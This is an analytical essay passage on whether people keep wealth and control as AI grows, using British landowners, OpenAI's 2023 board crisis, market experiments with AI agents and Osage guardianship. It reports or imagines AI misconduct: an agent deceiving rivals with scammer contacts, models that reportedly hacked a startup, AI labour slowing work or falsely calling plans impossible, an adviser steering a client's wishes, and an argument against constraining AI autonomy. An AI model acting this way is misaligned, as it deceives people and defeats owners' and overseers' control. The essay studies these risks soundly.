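The largest fortunes in Rothery's sample owed much to assets other than farmland. John Michael Williams, who left £1.6 million in 1880, came from a mining family and had put £90,000 into a Cornish railway. Sir Richard Sutton, who left about £1 million in 1918, owned 13,000 acres in the country and several streets in Mayfair. The Duke of Westminster, whose ancestors owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still one of the richest people in Britain. Landowners could profit from industry without understanding it if their land held coal or a growing city spread onto it.

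### Why the old owners fell behind

Millidge gives several reasons why the aristocracy lost its lead. One is that owners have limited power over the managers who run their companies, a point that belongs with the case of OpenAI's board. The others concern what owners can buy and how much of the gain they can keep.

The first reason is that capital changed form. Farmland gave a fairly predictable return. A cotton mill might fail, but a successful one could pay for a second and a third, and mill owners who started with very little became richer than families with thousands of acres. Millidge argues that computing power, AI systems and kinds of asset nobody can yet identify may outgrow today's shares and buildings in the same way.

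Millidge doubts that an index fund can keep an investor's share from shrinking in a fast-changing economy. An index holds companies that are already large, but in an industrial revolution most of the growth goes to new firms. Early industrialists often borrowed enough for one mill or mine and paid for expansion out of profits, so rich outsiders had no stake to buy. Founders of internet companies that needed little money kept large stakes for the same reason.

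Newcomers also gain because owners can't tell what their property is worth to someone else. Suppose any farmer could make £100 a year from a certain field after covering his own keep. The landlord knows this and can charge nearly all of it. A mill owner could make £1,000 on the same spot, but the landlord knows nothing about spinning, and the neighbours also have fields to let. The rent is perhaps £120, and the mill owner keeps the other £880 and builds another mill. To capture everything, the landlords would have had to act as a single monopolist and understand every tenant's business. Millidge expects human investors to have the same trouble with AI systems that trade on their own account, and those systems to save what they keep.

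The last reason is that the losses compound. Millidge argues that if newcomers capture even 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks towards zero. Millidge thinks that in practice the original owners keep less than half, so a few rounds would bring their share close to zero, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

Growth alone need not shrink an owner's share, however. According to *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (2025), average returns on capital have fallen from 7.5 to 5.6 per cent but remain well above the growth of incomes. When an economy grows 3 per cent a year and capital earns 5.6 per cent, an owner can spend nearly half of the return and still keep pace with growth. Even farmland, with a rent of 2.9 per cent and a price rise of 0.33 per cent, returned more than the economy's 2 per cent growth. A family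 that reinvested about three-fifths of its rent could have kept its share, before taxes, repairs and bad decades. Much of the decline in landowners' share therefore came from living on their rents. People without wages would also have to live on the income from their property, though in a much richer economy living costs could take a far smaller part of that income.

### The arithmetic of the human share

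Suppose people own everything at the start. Their wealth then grows at a rate *h*, and total wealth, which includes what AI systems hold, grows at a faster rate *g*. With continuous compounding, the human share after *t* years is

*share = e^(−(g − h)t)*

If human wealth grows 20 per cent a year and total wealth grows 25 per cent, the human share halves in about 14 years, while human wealth rises sixteenfold. After 46 years people own only a tenth of everything, but they are ten thousand times as rich as at the start. Millidge accepts this part of the argument and expects that people could live in great abundance while their share fell towards zero.

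People's share of total wealth falls faster when they lose more of the growth on their capital. In this example they keep a growth rate of 20 per cent out of a possible 25, so they lose a fifth of that growth. If they lose a fraction *ℓ* of it while total wealth multiplies by *G*, their share falls to *G^(−ℓ)*.

| Part of growth lost | Human share after thousandfold growth | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human share after millionfold growth |
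|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 times | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 501 times | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 251 times | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 32 times | 0.1% |

A leak of 1 per cent would hardly matter over any period people can plan for. Millidge is right about the direction, but a rapid loss of control over the economy would require a leak of tens of per cent.

The slide to zero also assumes that nothing flows back. Suppose that each year a fraction *a* of human wealth passes to AI systems, a fraction *b* of AI wealth passes to people, and both kinds of wealth otherwise grow equally fast. The human share *s* then changes at the rate

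*ds/dt = −as + b(1 − s)*

and it stops changing when *s* equals *b/(a + b)*. If 1 per cent leaks out each year and 0.5 per cent comes back, people end up with a third of all wealth, however long the process runs. Starting from full ownership, they would take about 46 years to fall halfway to that level.

A return flow of wealth from AI systems to people helps even when the AI systems are the better investors. Suppose AI wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. With no return flow, the human share of total wealth falls towards zero. If 0.5 per cent of AI wealth passes to people each year and no other wealth moves between them, the human share settles at 0.5/5, or a tenth.

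Wealth from the rest of the economy flowed back to British landowners in several ways. The Vyners of Lincolnshire built their wealth partly by marrying into London merchant families. A colliery on one of the Earl of Carnarvon's estates more than doubled the rent it paid him in the five years to 1924. AI systems would not marry into human families, but they might rent land from people, and a government could tax what they owned. The rent would last as long as people held something that AI systems needed and could not take without paying. For people to keep benefiting from the tax, the government would have to remain able to collect it and willing to pay them the proceeds.

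### Families that stayed rich

The best evidence that old family fortunes survive upheaval comes from surnames. Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, tracked 634 rare surnames through the estate records of 21,618 people. Rare surnames let researchers identify a family even when they can't link each parent to each child.

Clark and Cummins measured how much of a family's lead over average wealth, on a logarithmic scale, passes to the next generation. The figure is 0.43 to 0.50 when individual fathers are compared with their children, and about 0.75 for whole surname groups. They explain the gap by supposing that a person's wealth reflects both lasting family status and luck. Luck does not pass to the children, which lowers the figure for individual families, but it averages out across a whole surname.

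In the mid-nineteenth century, the richest surnames studied had typical fortunes at least 55 times the national norm. At a persistence rate of 0.75, a family that starts at 55 times the norm would still have 2.6 times the norm five generations later, compared with 1.1 times at a rate of 0.45. The surname rate stayed close to 0.75 throughout, even though Britain taxed large incomes and inheritances heavily between 1945 and 1980.

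Millidge's critics can fairly cite this as proof that a privileged group can stay ahead through industrialisation, two world wars and high taxes. But the family also fell from 55 times the norm to 2.6 times, losing 95 per cent of its relative position. The descendants are comfortable because the family began so far above the norm and the norm has risen so much since.

The study is also an imperfect test of what happened to landowners. Clark and Cummins chose their rich surnames by the wealth people left at death, a measure that at first excluded land, so the sample includes bankers and merchants as well as squires. In their model, families hand down an underlying status, and wealth is only a rough sign of it. A landowner's grandson with a good school and good connections could become a barrister or a company director and earn a new fortune. After full automation, schooling and connections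 would no longer lead to a well-paid job, and families would have to rely on their property alone.

Some landowners invested their rents in mines and railways and did very well. It was at least as common for people who had made money in business to buy land. Thompson found that 90 per cent of the millionaires who died before 1880 had done so, and that most of them founded landed families. The landed class therefore survived partly by admitting people whose wealth was overtaking its own, which gave those people a reason to defend landed property. Proposals to give AI systems property rights concern whether those systems could join human owners in the same way.

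### AI that works for its owners

A more direct reply to Millidge is that the leak would not occur if the AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals of the people it worked for. The mill owner in the earlier example kept £880 because he was working for himself. If the aristocracy had instead owned 80 per cent of the capital, and 80 per cent of all industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to making it richer, the landlords would have owned the mill and had expert advice on what a field was worth to a spinner.

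This reply is strong on the total human share, because an AI system that hands over everything it earns has nothing to reinvest. But it requires aligned AI to be about as productive as unaligned AI. Otherwise, the wealth of unaligned systems or their owners would grow faster. The reply also leaves open which people the AI works for. Even if the human share were 100 per cent, most people could own nothing, as in Trammell and Patel's economy.

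A second difficulty for Millidge is where an AI system would get its first savings. Much of what British landowners lost went to people who worked. *The Comfortable, the Rich, and the Superrich* describes a substantial fall in top income shares in the first half of the twentieth century, so industrialists were not the only ones gaining on the old families. Workers could save because they earned more than they needed to survive. An AI system paid no more than its running costs, as in Matthew Barnett's forecast of falling wages, would have nothing left to invest.

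Barnett thinks AI systems could still acquire wealth. They might earn more than their running costs until copies fill the labour market, and rules that limit copying could keep their pay up for longer. He compares them to freed slaves, who mostly received no property and had to start by working for wages. He also expects independent AI systems to appear in several ways. Developers may get an AI system's goals slightly wrong. A billionaire's AI may keep pursuing the billionaire's wishes after the billionaire dies and refuse to take orders from anyone else. Some people may create independent AI systems on purpose, much as parents want children who will lead their own lives.

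Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, and would use regulation to prevent them. The ban would cover systems that can copy themselves, own things and support themselves, but would allow those that complete business tasks under supervision. The commercial claim is doubtful. An employee who can run a project for a year is usually worth more than one who needs new instructions every hour, and firms will probably value AI systems the same way. Millidge does not expect the ban to last for ever, but hopes it would hold until people could merge with AI.

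### Whether a peaceful decline is bad

Barnett draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same landowners. He agrees that people's share of wealth and influence may become very small, but he distinguishes a peaceful loss of power from a violent one. In the peaceful case, people live under the same laws as AI systems and have a shrinking share of a fast-growing world. The loss would not be peaceful if AI systems stole people's wealth and left them destitute, or made the planet too hot to live on.

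Barnett points out that most industrial wealth was new, not taken from landowners. Some landowners profited by joining the industrialists, and even those who did nothing came to enjoy medicine and forms of travel that no duke had in 1750. Few people today would say that the aristocracy should have blocked industrialisation to protect its rank, although it might have delayed the process by some decades.

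Barnett goes further with a moral argument that compares AI systems to children, whom people are content to see grow up, become independent and take over the world from their parents. If an AI system has the kind of mind that entitles a person to freedom, he sees no good reason to refuse it the same standing because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine a law that required genetically engineered humans to serve their parents' wishes for life and brainwashed any who developed wishes of their own. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks the usual aims of AI alignment look uncomfortably similar. He accepts that AI systems are less predictable than children and that society should extend their freedoms gradually.

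This argument depends on AI systems having experiences or preferences that matter morally. Barnett expects that they will, because consciousness seems widespread among animals and acting intelligently in the world takes sophisticated perception and planning. The question is unsettled, but even someone who agrees with him has a reason to worry about the human share, because whoever holds the power decides whether the arrangement stays peaceful.

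Britain is a favourable case, and industrialisation went much worse for landowners in Russia. British landowners kept their seats in the House of Lords and their votes as they grew relatively poorer, and in 1907 they founded the Country Landowners Association to lobby governments. The laws that protected their estates also protected shopkeepers' savings and the factories of the industrialists who had overtaken them in wealth. The decline Barnett describes would stay peaceful only if AI systems that no longer needed people kept respecting human property, as British industrialists respected landowners' estates.

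## OpenAI's board in 2023: legal control and practical control

A British landlord whose rents were falling could still dismiss his steward, and the steward had to go. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

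### What the board could legally do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent and held no shares. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

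The nonprofit held only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's equity, plus a right to all profits above a cap on what investors could earn, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the company's plans. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had no seat on the board. The episode therefore tests an owner's right to direct an asset much more than the right to collect income from it.

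### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four directors voted Altman out and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. In court in 2026, Toner described a pattern of behaviour by Altman that included resisting the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which filled a 52-page document (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

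Investors began pushing back the next day. Anonymous sources told Forbes that the investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

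The same day, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed it when Fox Business obtained it (*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*), and the number later reached 745. They told the directors to resign and said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Many also stood to lose money. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman.

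Nadella made clear that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. He told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had rights to the technology, and said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The remaining directors discussed a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. He explained in 2026 that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) connects this fear with Microsoft's job offers and the threats to quit.

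Altman returned on 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-member board with Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as Metz (2023) reported. But the old directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board at first and got Altman to accept an investigation. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

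The board kept its legal powers throughout, but over a long weekend it lost the economic right to control the company. The directors could have refused to give in, but they would have been left with a company that had hardly any staff and whose technology Microsoft was free to use.

This is a single, unusual case. Boards regularly dismiss chief executives, and the decision usually stands. At OpenAI, the directors gave the staff little explanation, no one with a financial stake in the company had a reason to back the board, and a rich competitor was ready to hire the entire workforce.

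### More shares and less control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it to run charitable programmes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After long negotiations, OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

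| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, and all profits above the cap | 26% of equity at closing, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Control of the business | Full, down to management decisions | Safety and security decisions only |
| Choice of the company's directors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit appoints them; it or two-thirds of shareholders can remove them |
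| Control of AGI once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and employees and other investors held the rest. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz had argued that a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up would be more than half the company. New share issues have since diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22.5 per cent, but its value has grown. A tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) put it at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to future shares. The nonprofit gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025 per cent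 of that amount.

The Foundation still has substantial formal powers, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk limits would allow it.

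Those powers may be hard to use, because the people who would have to restrain the company also help to run it. According to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board by October 2026. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months with two-thirds of the vote. Assuming each share carries one vote, they could reach that threshold without the Foundation if about nine-tenths of their votes were in favor.

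Even so, the law protected the nonprofit better in 2025 than in 2023. The board had no way to prevent a staff walkout, but two state officials with the power to go to court stopped OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control. An owner with weak practical control can still keep much of what it owns if a government is willing to enforce its claim.

The courts have not settled whether OpenAI's move towards profit was lawful. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to have up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit and Altman removed. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, which would add many more owners who know little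 about what happens inside the company.

### Why owners know less than managers

The principal-agent problem gets worse when many people each own a little. If a company has 100,000 equal shareholders and its managers waste $10 million, each shareholder loses $100. If uncovering the waste would take $2,000 worth of one person's time, no shareholder will bother, although together they would gain 5,000 times that amount.

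Beren Millidge's remaining argument about the aristocracy rests on this problem. Managers focus on one company, whereas an investor in an index fund owns small stakes in hundreds and can't follow the personalities and internal arrangements that determine how each one runs. Millidge argues that in practice, ownership protects investors from the worst abuses but does little else. Companies run by AI systems would be even harder to supervise, because the systems would think faster than their owners, coordinate better with one another and work in industries their owners don't understand. People could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

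OpenAI's directors do not fit this account very well. There were only six of them, one of them, Sutskever, was the chief scientist, and they had a lot of evidence. They knew a lot about Altman but much less about what everyone else would do once he was gone. Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. Better information might have changed the directors' tactics, but it would not have given them anyone else to run the company.

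Millidge also has to explain why passive investing works as well as it does. Millions of people who couldn't name one director of a company they own shares in still receive dividends. They rely on auditors, courts, large shareholders and rival bidders, all of whom have something to gain from catching bad managers. If AI ran the company, those watchers would need to understand systems that outthink them, and they would probably need AI of their own to do it.

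### If the staff had been AI systems

The board lost because OpenAI's work depended on people who could leave. Owners would not have that problem with AI labour that had no wishes of its own. If OpenAI's 770 employees had been such AI systems, there would have been no letter, and the board could have given them a new manager on Monday morning. Altman would have gone to Microsoft with, at most, Brockman and a few others.

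Obedient AI labour would help whoever controlled the computers and the models. In 2023 the board did not have sole control of these, because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's machines. If Microsoft had cut off an AI workforce in breach of contract, the board could have sued and perhaps won, but the work would have stopped immediately and a court case takes months. Obedient AI labour therefore strengthens a legal owner who also has physical control or can get their rights enforced quickly and reliably.

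AI labour with aims of its own would have the same leverage as OpenAI's staff, and might have more. The staff needed a weekend to gather signatures, and a few dozen never signed. Thousands of copies of one model might all reach the same decision without consulting each other. They could also resist without resigning, by working slowly or telling the owner that a plan they disliked was impossible.

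Employees who left OpenAI would still have had homes and savings, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. An AI system that refused to work, however, would depend on its owner's servers unless someone else agreed to host a copy. Owners would therefore be safer if other firms and governments refused to host such systems, but Microsoft's offer in 2023 suggests that competitors might welcome them.

According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its own models had gone rogue and hacked a startup. The incident shows a failure of control, but it doesn't show that the models had lasting goals they would bargain for.

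### An owner whose mind can be changed

The owners discussed so far knew what they wanted but struggled to get it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a deeper problem in the February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. Kulveit's main complaint is that economists unknowingly carry assumptions from the human economy into a world of AGI. Two of these assumptions matter especially to anyone hoping to live from property.

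One assumption is that property rights will exist. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having a row in a database run by a state or a company. A state can enforce ownership only if it has a monopoly on force, can keep track of what is happening, and is willing to act. A model that takes property rights as given therefore makes a large assumption about who will govern.

The other is that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Economists mostly leave the question of where preferences come from to other fields, which does little harm while people deal with others of roughly equal ability. Kulveit asks readers to think instead of a five-year-old and her parents. The child wants things, but her parents can usually change what she wants. They may use force or trickery, but more often they point out a consequence she hadn't thought of or take her somewhere new. If they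 are religious, she will probably believe in God.

An adult dealing with a far more capable AI system might be in the child's position. For example, a widow with a million dollars in an index fund might have an AI adviser that talks with her every day. Over two years, it introduces her to a cause, finds her friends who support it, and answers each of her doubts truthfully. She then gives the cause her fund. She signs every document herself and would tell a court that she had never been happier with a decision. She may be right, but neither she nor the court could easily tell whether the AI had given her good advice or gradually steered her.

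Societies protect children with various rules about who may influence them and how. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar laws to shield their minds from certain kinds of interference. Economists could then no longer start from their usual assumption that individuals choose freely, he adds. One reader replied that modern societies already restrict addictive products and remain mostly liberal, so protection might be needed only in some areas. Protection also has its own dangers, as the court-appointed guardians of Osage oil owners showed.

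Kulveit backs the general warning with arithmetic. If an argument rests on ten assumptions, each 60 per cent likely to be right, and any one of them could overturn the result, the argument has a 0.6 per cent chance of holding (0.6 to the power of ten). That is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and many are not, because if courts still protect shareholders, the law probably also limits manipulation. Another reader objected that Kulveit never shows a particular prediction failing, and that a falling labour share, for instance, doesn't depend on whether AI systems are consumers or can change people's tastes. The objection is fair for the labour share but weaker for the question of who will enjoy the capital share, since that depends directly on what owners can be persuaded to do.

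The comparison with children also gives some reason for hope. Five-year-olds own nothing, can't leave and understand very little, yet most of them live well because their parents love them. An aligned AI adviser would be in a position like the parents', with great power over its client's wishes and no reason to abuse it.

### Agents that trade and run shops

Several experiments have put AI agents in charge of real or simulated money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices, and the shop lost money. The model did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were almost all of its customers. Anthropic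 noticed the losses because it was watching the accounts. With newer models, the shop had largely stopped making losses by the end of that year.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated contest in which AI agents operate competing vending machines and can write to one another for help. Earlier models tended to help, but when rivals asked the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it sent them the contact details of scammers. An owner who looked only at profits would have been pleased with this agent and would not have learned how it treats those who trust it.

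Microsoft researchers built a larger simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The shopping agents strongly tended to accept the first offer that reached them, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Such a habit costs each customer a little on every purchase, and a customer who sees only the final choice can't tell that there was a better offer.

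Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether owners notice when they are worse off. Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In one version of the market, the agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees actually handed over the goods. In other versions, some people had Anthropic's strongest model and others a smaller one. People with the stronger model got objectively better results, but those with the weaker one didn't notice that they were worse off. People's initial instructions to their agents, such as to bargain hard, made no clear difference to prices.

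The sums were small, and the participants were volunteers at an AI company. They probably knew more about AI agents than most people do, but those who did badly couldn't tell from their own deals. The difference in skill between two agents was enough to move money from one person to the other, even though each agent worked loyally for its client and nobody cheated.

### Whether better advice would solve the problem

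AI could also make scattered shareholders better informed than they have ever been, and perhaps harder to deceive than any board. In the earlier example, no shareholder would spend $2,000 to find out about a $100 loss. If an AI adviser could read the company's accounts for a dollar, every shareholder would have a reason to use one, and the advisers could coordinate their votes. Small investors would gain most, since large ones already pay analysts.

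Competition could also protect owners from their advisers. A five-year-old can't replace her parents, but the widow could ask several rival systems to find flaws in her adviser's suggestions. A manipulative adviser would then have to deceive her despite scrutiny from systems that would benefit from exposing it.

This works only if the rivals are independent. Advisers built on the same underlying model might share a blind spot or a goal, in which case ten would be little better than one. Owners also have to be able to tell which adviser is serving them well, and the people in *Project Deal* could not. Anyone can judge an investment fund by comparing it with the market as a whole, but there is no such index for a house sale or a change of heart about a charity. Patients can't judge a surgeon's skill for themselves either, so they rely partly on licensing, published results and the right to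 sue. Owners would need equivalents for AI advisers, and a government willing to run them.

Good advice would also do little for an owner with no leverage. A well-advised OpenAI board would have known that the staff would side with Altman. It might have explained itself sooner, or waited until it had a successor the staff would follow, but it would still have needed the staff's agreement to keep the company running.

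## Native American land and Osage oil: legal owners who lost their wealth

Unlike OpenAI's directors, many Native American landowners in the early twentieth century could not choose their own advisers, because a federal agency or a county court decided who managed their property and how much of the income they could spend. American law recognised them as owners throughout, but Native Americans lost about two-thirds of their land between 1887 and 1934. The Osage of Oklahoma, who had become rich from oil, lost millions of dollars to people whose official duty was to protect them.

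### From tribal land to private title

Before 1887, tribes generally held their reservations in common. The General Allotment Act of that year, better known as the Dawes Act, set out to divide them into private plots. Heads of household received 160 acres and children 40, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The government declared the remaining land surplus and offered it for sale.

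Suppose 1,000 families, each with three children, lived on a reservation of a million acres. Each family would receive 280 acres, and the other 720,000 acres would be surplus, so the tribe would lose 72 per cent of its land even without any fraud. Surplus land accounts for most of the actual loss, according to FEMA.

Many supporters of the act hoped that private title would protect Native Americans from losing more land, but others backed allotment because they expected it to speed up the loss, according to a history excerpted on Perlego. Tribes resisted, but the government pressed them and eventually allotted 118 of the 213 reservations. Most Native Americans were not citizens in 1887, so they could not vote for the Congress that made these rules.

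The private plots were hard to lose at first. Project 1492 explains that the government considered their owners "incompetent" and held each plot in trust for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent. That person became a citizen with full title and could sell the land, and local governments could tax it.

An owner with land but little cash could then lose the land over an unpaid tax bill. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, describes cases in which officials declared owners competent without telling them, so the owners learned of the tax only when the debt forced a sale. A blog is weak evidence for how often this happened, but the 1906 law is also called the Forced Fee Patenting Act (a fee patent is a full title), which suggests that many owners never asked for the change.

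Those who kept their plots often couldn't live off them. Much of the land was unsuitable for farming, and the federal government often spent no more than $10 a person each year on farm equipment, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. Officials who thought owners were using their land badly could make them lease it out, usually for little rent, and swindlers took more from them. Native Americans farmed less under the act than before, although it was supposed to turn them into farmers.

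By 1934, when Congress abandoned allotment, 48 million of the original 138 million acres remained, a loss of 65 per cent. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres, which would leave about 52 million. Historians judge the policy harshly on either figure. OSPI (2023), the education office of Washington State, quotes Francis Paul Prucha's verdict that "the allotment policy was a failure" because most Native Americans did not become self-supporting farmers or ranchers. John Collier, who ran the Bureau of Indian Affairs from 1933, blamed allotment for "poverty bordering on starvation in many areas" and a death rate twice that of white Americans. Prucha had no motive to exaggerate the policy's failings, whereas Collier did because he wanted to replace it.

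### How the Osage kept their oil

The Osage started from a stronger position. They had sold their reservation in Kansas and used the money to buy about 1.5 million acres in what became Oklahoma. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the Dawes Act did not apply to them because they had bought this land. The government could divide the reservation only if the tribe's council agreed, and in the 1890s the council refused.

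In 1900 the Bureau of Indian Affairs abolished the council, a move the anthropologist Garrick Bailey calls the bureau's "trump card". By 1904 a majority of a new tribal government favoured allotment, and Congress passed the Osage Allotment Act in 1906.

The most important concession Chief James Bigheart won was that the tribe would keep the oil and gas in common. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* recounts that individuals would own only the surface, so that outsiders could not buy up the oil and gas plot by plot. The tribe also avoided a sale of surplus land. It divided nearly the whole reservation among its 2,229 enrolled members, who each eventually received about 657 acres.

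Every enrolled member also received a headright, which federal judge Gregory Frizzell defined in *Fletcher v. United States* (2015) as the right to a quarterly payment of royalties from the tribe's minerals. The government collects the royalties and holds them in trust until it pays them out. The number of headrights has stayed at 2,229 since the roll closed, so an Osage born later could get one, or a fraction of one, only through someone else's death.

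According to the legal history site Famous Trials, a headright paid $221 in 1915 and $12,400 (about $200,000 today) in 1923. (The FBI's *Osage Indian Murder Cases* (1953) dates the $12,400 to 1933, which must be a slip, because the oil market had collapsed by then.) All the headrights together therefore paid about $27.6 million in 1923. For a few years the Osage all had equal shares in a very productive asset that other people ran, which is roughly what many people now hope to get from AI.

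### Guardians and their wards

The 1906 act let the Secretary of the Interior issue certificates of competency to Osage adults who could manage their own affairs. In 1912 Congress gave Oklahoma's county courts power over the finances and estates of Osage people without a certificate. According to Osage Culture, the courts appointed guardians, mostly local white lawyers and businessmen.

The U.S. Congress (1921) then declared every Osage a citizen but kept federal control over Osage property. Under the act, an adult with a certificate received the full income from a headright. An adult with neither a certificate nor a guardian received $1,000 a quarter, and the government invested the rest. If an adult had a guardian, the guardian received the income.

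At the 1923 rate, an Osage with a certificate collected $12,400. One without a certificate collected $4,000, and the remaining $8,400, less taxes, went into bonds or bank deposits in their name. A guardian collected the whole $12,400 and, according to the journalist Dennis McAuliffe, had to hand over only $4,000 of it. Ancestry largely determined who was restricted, because officials freed adults of less than half Indian descent from restrictions, while everyone else needed a certificate to be freed.

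Guardians could usually take their wards' money without forging anything. The historian Terry Wilson describes storekeepers who sold their wards unneeded goods at three or four times the usual price, and bankers who lent to their wards at outrageous interest. Other guardians took kickbacks from car dealers. McAuliffe cites a government study which estimated that, by December 1924, about 600 guardians were responsible for the disappearance of $8 million. That is an average of more than $13,000 per guardian, and the total is nearly 30 per cent of all headright payments in 1923.

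In 1924 the Native American writer Gertrude Bonnin and two colleagues, Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen, published *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a report mainly about neighbouring tribes supervised by the same kind of courts. The three explained why nobody local stopped the thefts. Banks wanted the guardian's deposits, merchants wanted the ward's business, and the guardian's friends wanted loans, "not forgetting the judge, who is anxious to be re-elected." Oklahoma had about two million people, so the Osage were roughly one voter in a thousand.

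One case in the report concerns Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman. She had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband, and they brought in at least $15,000 a year. Her guardian told her that she had no money and occasionally gave her a dollar or two, which he called a personal loan. He took her car and her furniture, including the kitchen stove, and placed a newspaper notice warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill, he refused to pay for treatment, and the baby died. She tried to have the guardian removed, but the county court would not hear evidence of her poverty.

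Roberts could not sell her stake, as a shareholder who distrusts a manager can, or dismiss her guardian. She had to ask for help from the same court that supervised him. Federal lawyers had more success. In 1924 the Interior Department filed 25 lawsuits to recover Osage money from dishonest guardians, but every defendant settled out of court and so avoided a criminal trial.

### Killing for an inheritance

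A dishonest guardian could take the income from a headright without owning it, but someone who married an Osage could inherit the headright itself. Under the 1906 act, which the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (1925) quotes, a dead member's property passed to the member's legal heirs under Oklahoma law, and those heirs could be white.

William Hale, a cattleman who controlled a bank and much of local politics, used this rule against one family. The FBI's account of the scheme is detailed, though it praises the bureau's own agents and describes Osage customs with contempt. Lizzie Q, an elderly Osage woman, had an estate of about $200,000 and three daughters, Anna, Mollie and Rita. Mollie was married to Hale's nephew, Ernest Burkhart, and Lizzie's will left most of her estate to Mollie and the couple's children.

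If Anna died before her mother, Lizzie, half of Anna's $100,000 would go to Lizzie and then to the Burkharts, but if Lizzie died first, most of it would go to other relatives. In May 1921 hunters found Anna's body in a ravine with a bullet hole in the skull. Lizzie died two months later.

In March 1923 a bomb destroyed Rita's house and killed her and a servant. Her estate of about $150,000 would otherwise have passed to Mollie, her only surviving sister, but Rita and her husband had made a joint will that left everything to whichever of them lived longer. That will was the only legal protection that worked. Her husband survived her by four days, so the money went to his daughter in Arkansas, whom Hale had never heard of.

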